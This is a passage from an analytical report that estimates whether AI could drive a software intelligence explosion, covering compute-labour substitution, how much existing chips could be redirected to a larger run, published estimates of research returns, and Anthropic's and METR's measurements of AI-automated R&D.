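He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, gives about a 15 percent chance of a software gain of that size, which is within his range.

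### Compute and labour since AlexNet

The formula can be checked against history. A reader commenting on Forethought's note pointed out that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012. The number of people working on frontier AI had grown by only three or four. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, researchers should have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies should have lost interest in buying more chips.

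In the model, a company that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to how much that input adds to research. Suppose compute and labour mattered equally in 2012, and that compute per researcher has since grown about 30,000-fold. Compute's share of research spending should then have fallen from half to 11 percent if ρ is −0.2, or to less than 2 percent if ρ is −0.4. Ho and Whitfill estimate that the actual share at OpenAI is between 59 and 75 percent.

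This is strong evidence against a low elasticity between labour and raw compute. It is much weaker evidence against the version based on near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown enormously since 2012, so a company has had to buy far more compute to keep running the same number of near-frontier experiments. That would explain why chips still take up so much of the budget.

Davidson has a separate argument against the near-frontier version. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. However, the number that each company can run may matter more than the world's total. A company that increases both the size of its largest run and its compute for experiments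 100 times can run as many large experiments as before, and the leading companies have been taking a growing share of the world's chips.

The acceleration at Anthropic in 2026 doesn't show which value of ρ is right either. Cotra estimated that AI had multiplied research labour there about tenfold and that software was improving two to three times as fast. With tenfold labour, the formula gives a speed-up of 2.4 at ρ = −0.4 and 3.2 at ρ = 0, and the measurements are far too rough to tell these apart. The speed-ups differ clearly only when labour has grown a hundredfold or more. Cotra also had to assume a relationship between labour and compute to get the tenfold figure.

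At ρ = −0.4, the formula implies that a tenfold cut in labour makes research four times slower, while a tenfold increase makes it only 2.4 times faster. So even if Chan and colleagues are right that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, more or faster researchers might not help a lot.

### An experiment that could decide it

The most direct test would be for an AI company to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare how much each team improves its models. Cunningham and colleagues call this the ideal source of data but an expensive one, and suggest reducing the cost by replacing human labour with AI labour. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

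A company could see the effect of a high ratio of labour to compute by cutting a team's compute rather than hiring a vast workforce. With equal weights, a team working with a hundredth of its usual compute would be 10 times slower if ρ is 0, 17 times slower if it is −0.2, 26 times slower if it is −0.4 and 50 times slower if it is −1. Differences that large should be measurable, although the teams would need time to adapt.

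That experiment would not show whether results from small trials hold up in large ones. To find out, researchers would have to test many methods at progressively larger scales, including methods that had worked at small scale and some that had looked unpromising. Ho and Whitfill propose both kinds of experiment, and note that tests at the largest scale need as much compute as a frontier training run. Few organisations could run such tests, and those that could are short of chips.

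Nobody appears to have run the randomised version at an AI company. Whitfill and Wu said in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed field experiments inside AI companies as future work.

The closest test of this view so far is one that METR published in July 2026. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1 percent of extra speed. The agents' spending covered both their own running costs and the chips for their experiments, so the test can't separate a shortage of compute from a shortage of good ideas.

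## Whether existing chips could be redirected to a much larger run

If no chips are idle, a developer that wants to enlarge a training run faster than chip supply grows has to take chips from its experiments, its customers or another company. The run could grow more this way if the largest runs now use only a small share of the available compute.

### How developers divide their compute

The best figures on how an AI developer divides its compute spending are for OpenAI in 2024. That September, OpenAI showed investors documents listing yearly compute costs of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total for research and development (R&D) $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs for released models,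 chiefly GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total. That is about 10 percent of R&D compute spending and 7 percent of all compute spending. The totals are approximate because the documents included projections for the last quarter of the year.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

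| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent. These shares also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often, between trials and after failed jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

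A run's share of yearly compute can also understate how much of the fleet it uses while it lasts. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months in mid-2024. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 390,000 a year later, so it may have had around 200,000 during the run. If so, GPT-4.5 used between a fifth and a half of the fleet. Adding all of OpenAI's other chips would have made the run only two to five times larger, far less than the 10 percent figure suggests.

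Since then OpenAI's fleet has grown much faster than its known training runs. The fleet reached 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that August, took less training compute than GPT-4.5. A run with as many chips as GPT-4.5's would have used 2 to 6 percent of that fleet. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models in late 2024, but the largest run it disclosed the next year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000.

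According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, after giving R&D more than half in 2024. How the leading developers now divide their R&D budgets is mostly secret, and Cunningham and colleagues list it among the biggest unknowns in the study of AI that improves AI.

### The size of a redirected run

One H100-equivalent running at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Together they could have performed about 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, roughly a hundred times the training compute of Grok 4.

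The table applies the same calculation to other groups of chips:

| Chips used for 100 days | H100-equivalents | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single site in March 2026 | 0.7 million | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 5 |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.2 × 10²⁷ | 10 |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 6.0 × 10²⁷ | 12 |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2026 | about 6 million | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 41 |
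| Five leading developers, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 42 |
| World count published in January 2026 | 15 million | 5.2 × 10²⁸ | 104 |
| All chips running, end of 2026 | about 42 million | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 290 |

Both rows for the end of 2026 are projections. If chip sales have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies will have bought about 53 million H100-equivalents by then. About 42 million of those will be running if installation takes three months. OpenAI plans to triple its compute spending, which, together with better chips, would multiply its fleet by three or four, to between 5 and 7 million H100-equivalents.

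The five developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind (1.6 million), Anthropic (1.2 million), Meta Superintelligence Labs (1.0 million) and SpaceXAI (0.6 million). Some of these estimates are rough. DeepMind's could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses.

Different technical assumptions would change every figure in the table by up to about a factor of two. Denain and Wu assume that MiniMax and Z.ai got only 15 to 35 percent of peak speed from their chips in ordinary training, and at 25 percent the figures would fall by three-eighths. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent by its speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice the 10¹⁵ operations per second used here. A developer that could train entirely in this less precise format might get nearly double the operations.

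The comparison with Grok 4 overstates the possible jump, because Grok 4 is well over a year old. A run on all of Colossus 2 would only match the 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the fivefold yearly trend implies for December 2026. A run on OpenAI's whole fleet could use about four times that much compute, and a run on all the world's chips about 29 times. If a developer has already completed a larger run in secret, the remaining jump is smaller.

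### What a developer would give up

A developer that moved chips from serving customers to training would lose a lot of revenue for little extra compute. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year in May 2026. If it had stopped serving customers for 100 days, it would have lost about $12 billion in sales while still paying rent on the chips, and some customers would have moved to competitors for good. If customers use half of a developer's compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2025, redirecting all of it can at most double the compute available for training.

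Experiments are a more attractive source of chips. A developer that raised the final run's share of R&D compute from 10 to 50 percent could use five times as much compute for that run without losing sales. This would slow software research for as long as the run lasted, and for longer if the run went badly. Grok 4 may show what happens when a developer commits to a large run before its methods are good enough. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some people suspect that it lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements.

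A developer can most easily pause experiments just after a round of them has produced a method it trusts. It could then stop most experiments for three months and use the chips for the larger run. So the need for experiments doesn't rule out a large redirected run, but it does make a developer unlikely to keep most of its chips on final runs all the time.

Some chips are also hard to combine in one run. About half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, measured by electrical power, was in Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and the rest was in Nvidia and Google chips. The three companies' chips need different software and run at different speeds, so in ordinary training the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones at every step.

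### Chips in other companies' hands

The leading developers rent many of their chips under long contracts, often for five years. A company that wants a competitor's chips therefore has to wait for the contract to end or pay someone to give up capacity. OpenAI also cannot reassign the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Those chips may add as much as a quarter to the compute behind those models.

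Still, large blocks of chips moved between companies within months in 2026. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 also covers part of Colossus 2 and costs $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX, xAI's new owner, has agreed to rent Google another 110,000 GPUs, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, for $920 million a month from October. The Google deal comes to about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, roughly three times what Epoch thinks Meta was paying under long contracts in late 2025. At that price, a million H100-equivalents for 100 days would cost almost $11 billion. A rich developer could pay that, but only if enough chips were available to rent.

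Google could gather more compute than any other single company by reassigning chips it already owns. Epoch's central estimate is that Google had 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 and that DeepMind used slightly under half. Giving DeepMind the rest would have roughly doubled its compute, but would have taken chips from Google's cloud customers, advertising and search. Meta could also have roughly doubled its AI lab's compute by taking chips from the systems that recommend posts and ads.

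A merger could have a similar effect. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 1.7 times what OpenAI had alone. The five leading developers together had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI.

Only a government could go much further. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a US government would have to deal with only a few owners. Epoch AI also estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If those shares still hold at the end of 2026, the United States has about 30 million H100-equivalents running, enough for 200 times Grok 4's training compute in 100 days. China has about 4 million, probably fewer than OpenAI uses. Commandeering all the American chips would shut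 down most of the country's commercial AI, so it is hard to imagine outside an emergency.

### Training across several sites

Few of these chips are in the same place. Epoch AI tracks 86 data centre sites that together hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Five of the largest are Colossus 2, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Meta's Prometheus, the Amazon site in New Carlisle that Anthropic uses, and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta. On Epoch's figures and forecasts, these five would together hold about 5 million H100-equivalents by late 2026. Running for 100 days, those chips could supply about 35 times the compute used to train Grok 4, but the sites have five different owners.

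In the simplest form of multi-site training, every site holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. After each step, the sites exchange and average the changes they have computed to keep the copies identical. Suppose the model has 5 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and each change takes two bytes. Each site then has to send about 10 terabytes, or 80 terabits, per step. This takes 8 seconds over a link that carries 10 terabits per second. If the calculations in a step take 30 seconds and the chips wait during the exchange, they are idle for about a fifth of the time. At 1 terabit per second, the exchange takes 80 seconds and the chips are idle for almost three-quarters of the time.

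Developers can reduce the time chips spend waiting for data from other sites by exchanging data while the chips keep calculating, or by letting each site train alone for many steps between exchanges. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, so training across sites works at large scale. But Google owned all the sites and the network between them. A developer that acquired chips at a dozen new sites would first need fibre links with enough capacity, which could take longer to arrange than the run itself.

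Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute. Much of the work is running copies of the model on practice problems, and each copy can run alone as long as it receives updated parameters from time to time. A developer could therefore do this part of training on chips built for serving customers, even if those chips have no fast connection to the main site. Distance between sites becomes less of a limit on redirection as reinforcement learning makes up more of training.

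Data also limits the main part of the run. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so a run a hundred times larger than Grok 4 needs ten times the text, about 400 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion. A developer without that much good text would have to repeat some of it, generate more with existing models or spend more of the run on reinforcement learning. It would probably gain less than expected from a hundred times the compute.

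### Chips waiting for installation or power

Chips that companies have bought but not yet switched on are slack in the strict sense, because using them would take nothing away from other work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when they are delivered and ready for installation. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other 4 to 8 million were in warehouses, in transit, inside unfinished servers or in buildings without enough power.

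If all of these chips had started running on the same day, the stock of running chips would have grown by between 25 and 67 percent, equal to three to seven months of growth in supply. But they belonged to many owners, and most were partway through a process that takes a few months, so no single developer could have used them all for one run.

A larger backlog can build up when a problem delays the whole industry. In early 2025, overheating in server racks held up many of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months after cloud companies had received them. Once engineers fix such a fault, several months of deliveries can come online at about the same time. The same could happen at a single site if its chips arrive before its grid connection.

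Epoch doubts that such a backlog could keep growing for long. Companies may buy chips they can't yet install to secure a place in the queue, but doing so every year would waste a lot of money, and chip sales would eventually fall. However, the evidence on installation delays is thin, and Epoch's figures are based mostly on one company, CoreWeave. An average can also mislead. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, and two-thirds of all chips waited a year while the rest started at once, 60 percent of the stock would be running, compared with only 40 percent if every chip waited a year.

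### One jump and its size

The compute in a run is the developer's stock of chips multiplied by the share used for the run, the speed each chip achieves and the length of the run. Redirection raises only the share, which can't exceed 100 percent. A developer that raises the share from 10 to 50 percent increases the run's compute fivefold, but further redirection can at most double it.

At the recent rate of supply growth, a jump by a factor f equals ln(f)/ln(2.5) years of growth:

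| Redirection | Jump in training compute | Equivalent supply growth |
|---|---|---|
| Adding customers' half of the fleet to a run that uses all R&D chips | 2× | 9 months |
| Raising the run's share of R&D compute from 10% to 50% | 5× | 1.8 years |
| Raising it from 10% to 100% | 10× | 2.5 years |
| Using the whole fleet instead of 5% of it | 20× | 3.3 years |

Suppose a developer makes the fivefold jump and then returns its chips to experiments, so that final runs again get 10 percent of R&D compute. If its chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year, ordinary runs will take 1.8 years to reach the size of the exceptional one. The developer gets a future model early, but for most of that time it can't train a larger one without redirecting its chips again.

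A much larger run would increase capability by less than it increased compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that ten times the effective compute makes the tasks an AI can complete about 2.8 times as long. METR has measured task length doubling every 129 days since 2023, and at that pace a tenfold increase in compute equals a little over six months of progress. A fivefold increase equals about four and a half months. Even a run 290 times the size of Grok 4, using all the world's chips, would equal only about 16 months.

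By this measure, one developer redirecting its own chips could produce several months of progress in one step, but not years. The estimate assumes that methods don't change, so it could be too low for a run that also uses a new method, especially one whose advantage grows with scale.

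## Whether software research pays for itself fast enough

Redirecting existing chips can bring progress forward by months, so a jump of several years would have to come mostly from software. On a fixed stock of chips, software progress can keep accelerating only if r, the returns to software research, is above 1. Most published estimates of r are close to 1, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

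### Measuring the returns

When progress is steady, r is the ratio of two growth rates:

r = g_A / g_R

g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Both are logarithmic, so anything that triples in a year grows at ln 3, or 1.10. The ratio works because steady progress means that research effort is growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of new ideas. If efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, r is 1.10/0.69, or about 1.6. If both triple, r is 1.

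Research effort includes people, experiments and, increasingly, AI. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of these inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending. The weights are right if companies spend their money where it helps most.

The estimate of r depends heavily on which inputs count as research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts the growth of staff at 2.3-fold a year (a log growth rate of 0.85) and of experimental compute at 3.7-fold (1.3), with compute making up two-thirds of spending. Weighted by spending, total effort grows at a log rate of 1.15. If efficiency triples every year, r is 1.3 when only staff count as effort and 0.96 when experiments count too. With a fixed stock of chips, only the staff's third of the effort can grow, which cuts the effective r to about 0.3.

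Progress hasn't been steady either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. When progress is speeding up, the ratio understates r, unless the speed-up came from a one-off gain such as reasoning models. Leaving AI's own work out of research effort biases the ratio upward, because effort then seems to grow more slowly than it does.

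### Why estimates of efficiency growth differ

Most estimates of efficiency growth range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and a few reach 16- to 20-fold. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho describes two ways to make these estimates, both of which rely on too little data.

The simpler way is to pick a level of performance, find models that reach it with less and less training compute, and measure how fast the requirement falls. Few models qualify, so a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would multiply efficiency by 240 million in a year.

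The alternative is to fit a statistical model to the compute, performance and release dates of many systems. This uses more data but needs assumptions. For example, Ho's own earlier model assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this error could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

The estimates also differ in what they cover. Some include only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, because developers publish little about the compute they use in later stages. Others measure the compute needed to run a model. Those that rely on benchmarks may be too high, since developers can train a model to do well on a test without making it much more useful.

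The table shows estimates that Ho, Cunningham and Karthik Tadepalli, an economic modeller at the research institute GovAI, have compiled. The last column divides each estimate by Tadepalli's figure for growth in research staff, 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training methods at small scale | 1.5× | 0.5 |
| Pre-training methods at frontier scale | 2.5× | 1.1 |
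| Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3× (1.5–64×) | 1.3 |
| Running a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2× (1.5–6.8×) | 1.4 |
| Training to a fixed score on a combined index of benchmarks | 6× (2–50×) | 2.1 |
| Ho's best guess for all stages of training | 10× (2–50×) | 2.7 |
| Training to a fixed score on the same combined index, with a different statistical method | 20× (7–40×) | 3.5 |

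Ho is wary of his own best guess, that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make DeepSeek-V3's software about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better data and from methods that work better at larger scale.

Individual cases suggest slower growth. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on a standard knowledge test, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2's text prediction fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. These cases don't rule out tenfold growth a year because they mostly omit gains from later stages of training, the source of much recent progress.

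### Published values of r

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares its estimate of r with earlier ones, including one from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues that used data from computer chess.

| Study | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
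| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several kinds of software | none given | 1–4 |

Several of these estimates use the same few studies of algorithmic progress, so they are not fully independent. Among the ranges with a central value, only Ho and Whitfill's for language models lies entirely above 1. Their correction for fixed compute divides returns by about three, which would reduce 1.89 to about 0.6.

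Ho points out that several estimates of r are based on efficiency growing threefold a year, and that using tenfold instead would roughly double r. But these estimates also count gains from larger training runs as the work of researchers, which makes r too high. Given both corrections, he considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, though still possible.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

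Using a single r assumes that better software is equivalent to more interchangeable researchers. Tadepalli instead models research as many different tasks and distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output AI gets from a unit of compute on those tasks. A new model that writes better code with the same compute is a gain in efficiency, because AI could already write code.

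Two ceilings limit total research output, R:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / H^(1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, X is the amount of AI labour in researcher-equivalents, and H is the share of tasks that only people can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so extra work on one task can't fully make up for a shortage on another. The first ceiling is all the labour available. The second exists because people have to do the human-only tasks, however much AI labour there is.

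Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and AI labour worth another 9,000, and σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. If AI can do half the tasks, the company gets as much research done as 4,200 people would without AI. Unlimited AI labour would raise that only to about 5,900. If AI labour stayed at 9,000 but AI learned to do 90 percent of the tasks, the company would get as much done as 10,000 people. Learning more tasks beyond that would add nothing, because the same AI labour would have to cover more of them.

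Both ceilings therefore have to rise fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. Tadepalli uses "efficiency returns" for the number of times AI labour doubles with each doubling of cumulative research, and "capability returns" for the number of times the second ceiling doubles. An explosion requires both to exceed 1.

Tadepalli uses a weighted average of four growth rates for efficiency. Half the weight goes to the 3.2-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on science questions. An earlier study inferred that figure from the prices of open models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half is split equally among estimates for training language models (2.7-fold), for training image recognition models (2.5-fold), and for the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments that didn't depend on scale (1.1-fold). The weighted average of the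 natural logs of these rates is 0.92, which gives efficiency returns of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The first estimate alone would give 1.36 and the last only 0.10.

Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can do. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much work a given horizon covers. On this estimate, each doubling of the horizon removes about 60 percent of the work that only people can do. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, so doubling cumulative research raises the second ceiling about 11-fold.

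The uncertainty is large. Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence:

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli says the 49 percent is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. It depends on the chosen ranges, and the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of draws. Tadepalli therefore thinks a government that wanted to slow frontier AI would do better to target efficiency.

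The capability figure is less certain than its distance from 1 suggests. The share of work that each doubling removes comes from just 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks down to one hour would cut the capability returns to about 1.4. If tasks also couldn't substitute for each other at all (σ = 0), the returns would be about 0.5. METR's test tasks may also be a poor guide to AI research, since they have clearer goals and need less background knowledge than real work.

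The model's biggest omission is compute for experiments and training. Its chips only run AI researchers, who never have to wait for an experiment to finish and always have enough training budget to use a new method. Tadepalli acknowledges that experimental compute could be one of the largest bottlenecks and describes the paper as a theory of AI labour, not a full account of compute. Scarce chips could therefore still prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold.

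The efficiency estimates don't remove this problem, because they come from years when developers kept increasing their training and experimental compute. Counting experimental compute as part of research effort would lower the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. Tadepalli includes that possibility at the edge of the simulation's range, but the simulation doesn't show what happens when experimental compute stops growing.

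In the model, AI also never takes over every task, and superhuman judgement about what to research is represented only as greater efficiency. People who expect AI to surpass the best researchers in a few years might reasonably think the model underestimates the possible acceleration.

### A threshold for the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strongly an improvement in today's AI helps produce the next one. In their model, the feedback loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three elasticities is above 1:

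(efficiency gained from research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues set the first of the three elasticities, r, to 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year.

They estimate the last one from Epoch's index, the ECI, on which doubling a model's training compute has typically added about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. The loop then sustains itself if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which requires each point to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15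 percent.

The middle elasticity is the least certain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers said in a 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), well below 15 percent.

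Even 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and engineering is only part of research. If labour and experiments matter equally, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research output, which comes to 4.4 percent per point. The engineers' gain also came partly from using more chips to run AI, and a company with a fixed number of chips would have to take them from other uses.

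However, 9 percent is an average over a period when the benefit was rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would be unlikely to make that change unless AI had become much more useful. But greater usefulness also means that research effort has grown faster than the calculation assumes, and if efficiency growth hasn't sped up to match, r is below 1.

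Reports from Anthropic's staff suggest that the return per point could now be above the threshold. In November, Cotra cited informal reports of a twelvefold gain, three times the figure in the earlier survey. If Anthropic's models gained fewer than about eight ECI points between the two reports, the return per point was above 15 percent. If labour is only half of research, that limit falls to about four points. However, the two reports may not be comparable, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

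Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the loop could speed up only part of AI progress. It needs AI that is good at finding better algorithms, and a computer can often check whether an algorithm is better. AI could get much better at this, and at mathematics and coding, but improve slowly at work that is harder to check, even as training becomes far more efficient.

### Why the two models reach different verdicts

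The two papers give similar central values for r, 1.07 and 1. They differ mainly in what they assume better software can do with a fixed stock of chips.

| | Tadepalli | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for running AI researchers | Fixed, but better software runs more of them | Fixed, and the main estimate adds no copies |
| Training compute | Left out | Fixed, but better algorithms can fully replace it |
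| Experimental compute | Left out | Fixed, and may weaken the loop |
| Question | Would progress keep accelerating in the long run? | Is the loop strong enough now? |
| Result | Both conditions hold in 49 percent of draws | About 9 percent per point, below the threshold of 15 |

In Tadepalli's model, once AI can do nearly all the tasks, doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce. In Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, doubling efficiency makes AI 4.5 points smarter, and each point raises research effort by 9 percent, so effort rises by only about half. In an appendix, they add a second loop, in which AI becomes cheaper to run, that could push the total above the threshold. They think this loop is weak at present because METR's agents quickly ran out of easy improvements in the NanoGPT test.

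Both results can therefore be right. The loop may be too weak to sustain itself today but become strong enough when AI can do more of the research. Both papers could also overestimate progress under fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms can replace training compute one for one, while Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of the best methods need larger training runs to produce their gains.

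A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably while other inputs grow. If r is 1 and staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates, the loop eventually multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by at least 1/(1 − G), where G is the product of the three elasticities. At 9 percent per point, G is about 0.6, and efficiency would grow at least 2.5 times as fast as without the loop. If staff and chips stopped growing, the same loop would only make the slowdown more gradual. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before therefore doesn't show that r is above 1.

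### What AI companies have published

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's share of its research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much research and development AI does, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its compute. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. By this measure, AI completed 26 percent of the work in August with only high-level supervision. Anthropic published only totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks remain or whether they delay the rest.

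Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This could greatly overstate the gain in research, because more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. In a more relevant comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better choices than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models.

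Surveys outside Anthropic give lower figures. Technical workers told METR in early 2026 that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. METR (2026) also reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it gave little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these.

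METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic measured results more directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR includes other companies' models, the figure is only 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

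AI was still mainly helping human researchers. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life". This fits Cunningham and colleagues' description of a loop that still relies on people. But Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments does not set a low limit on acceleration.

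Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. These thresholds concern the pace of progress, so a company can cross them whether r is above or below 1.

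### The measurement that would help most

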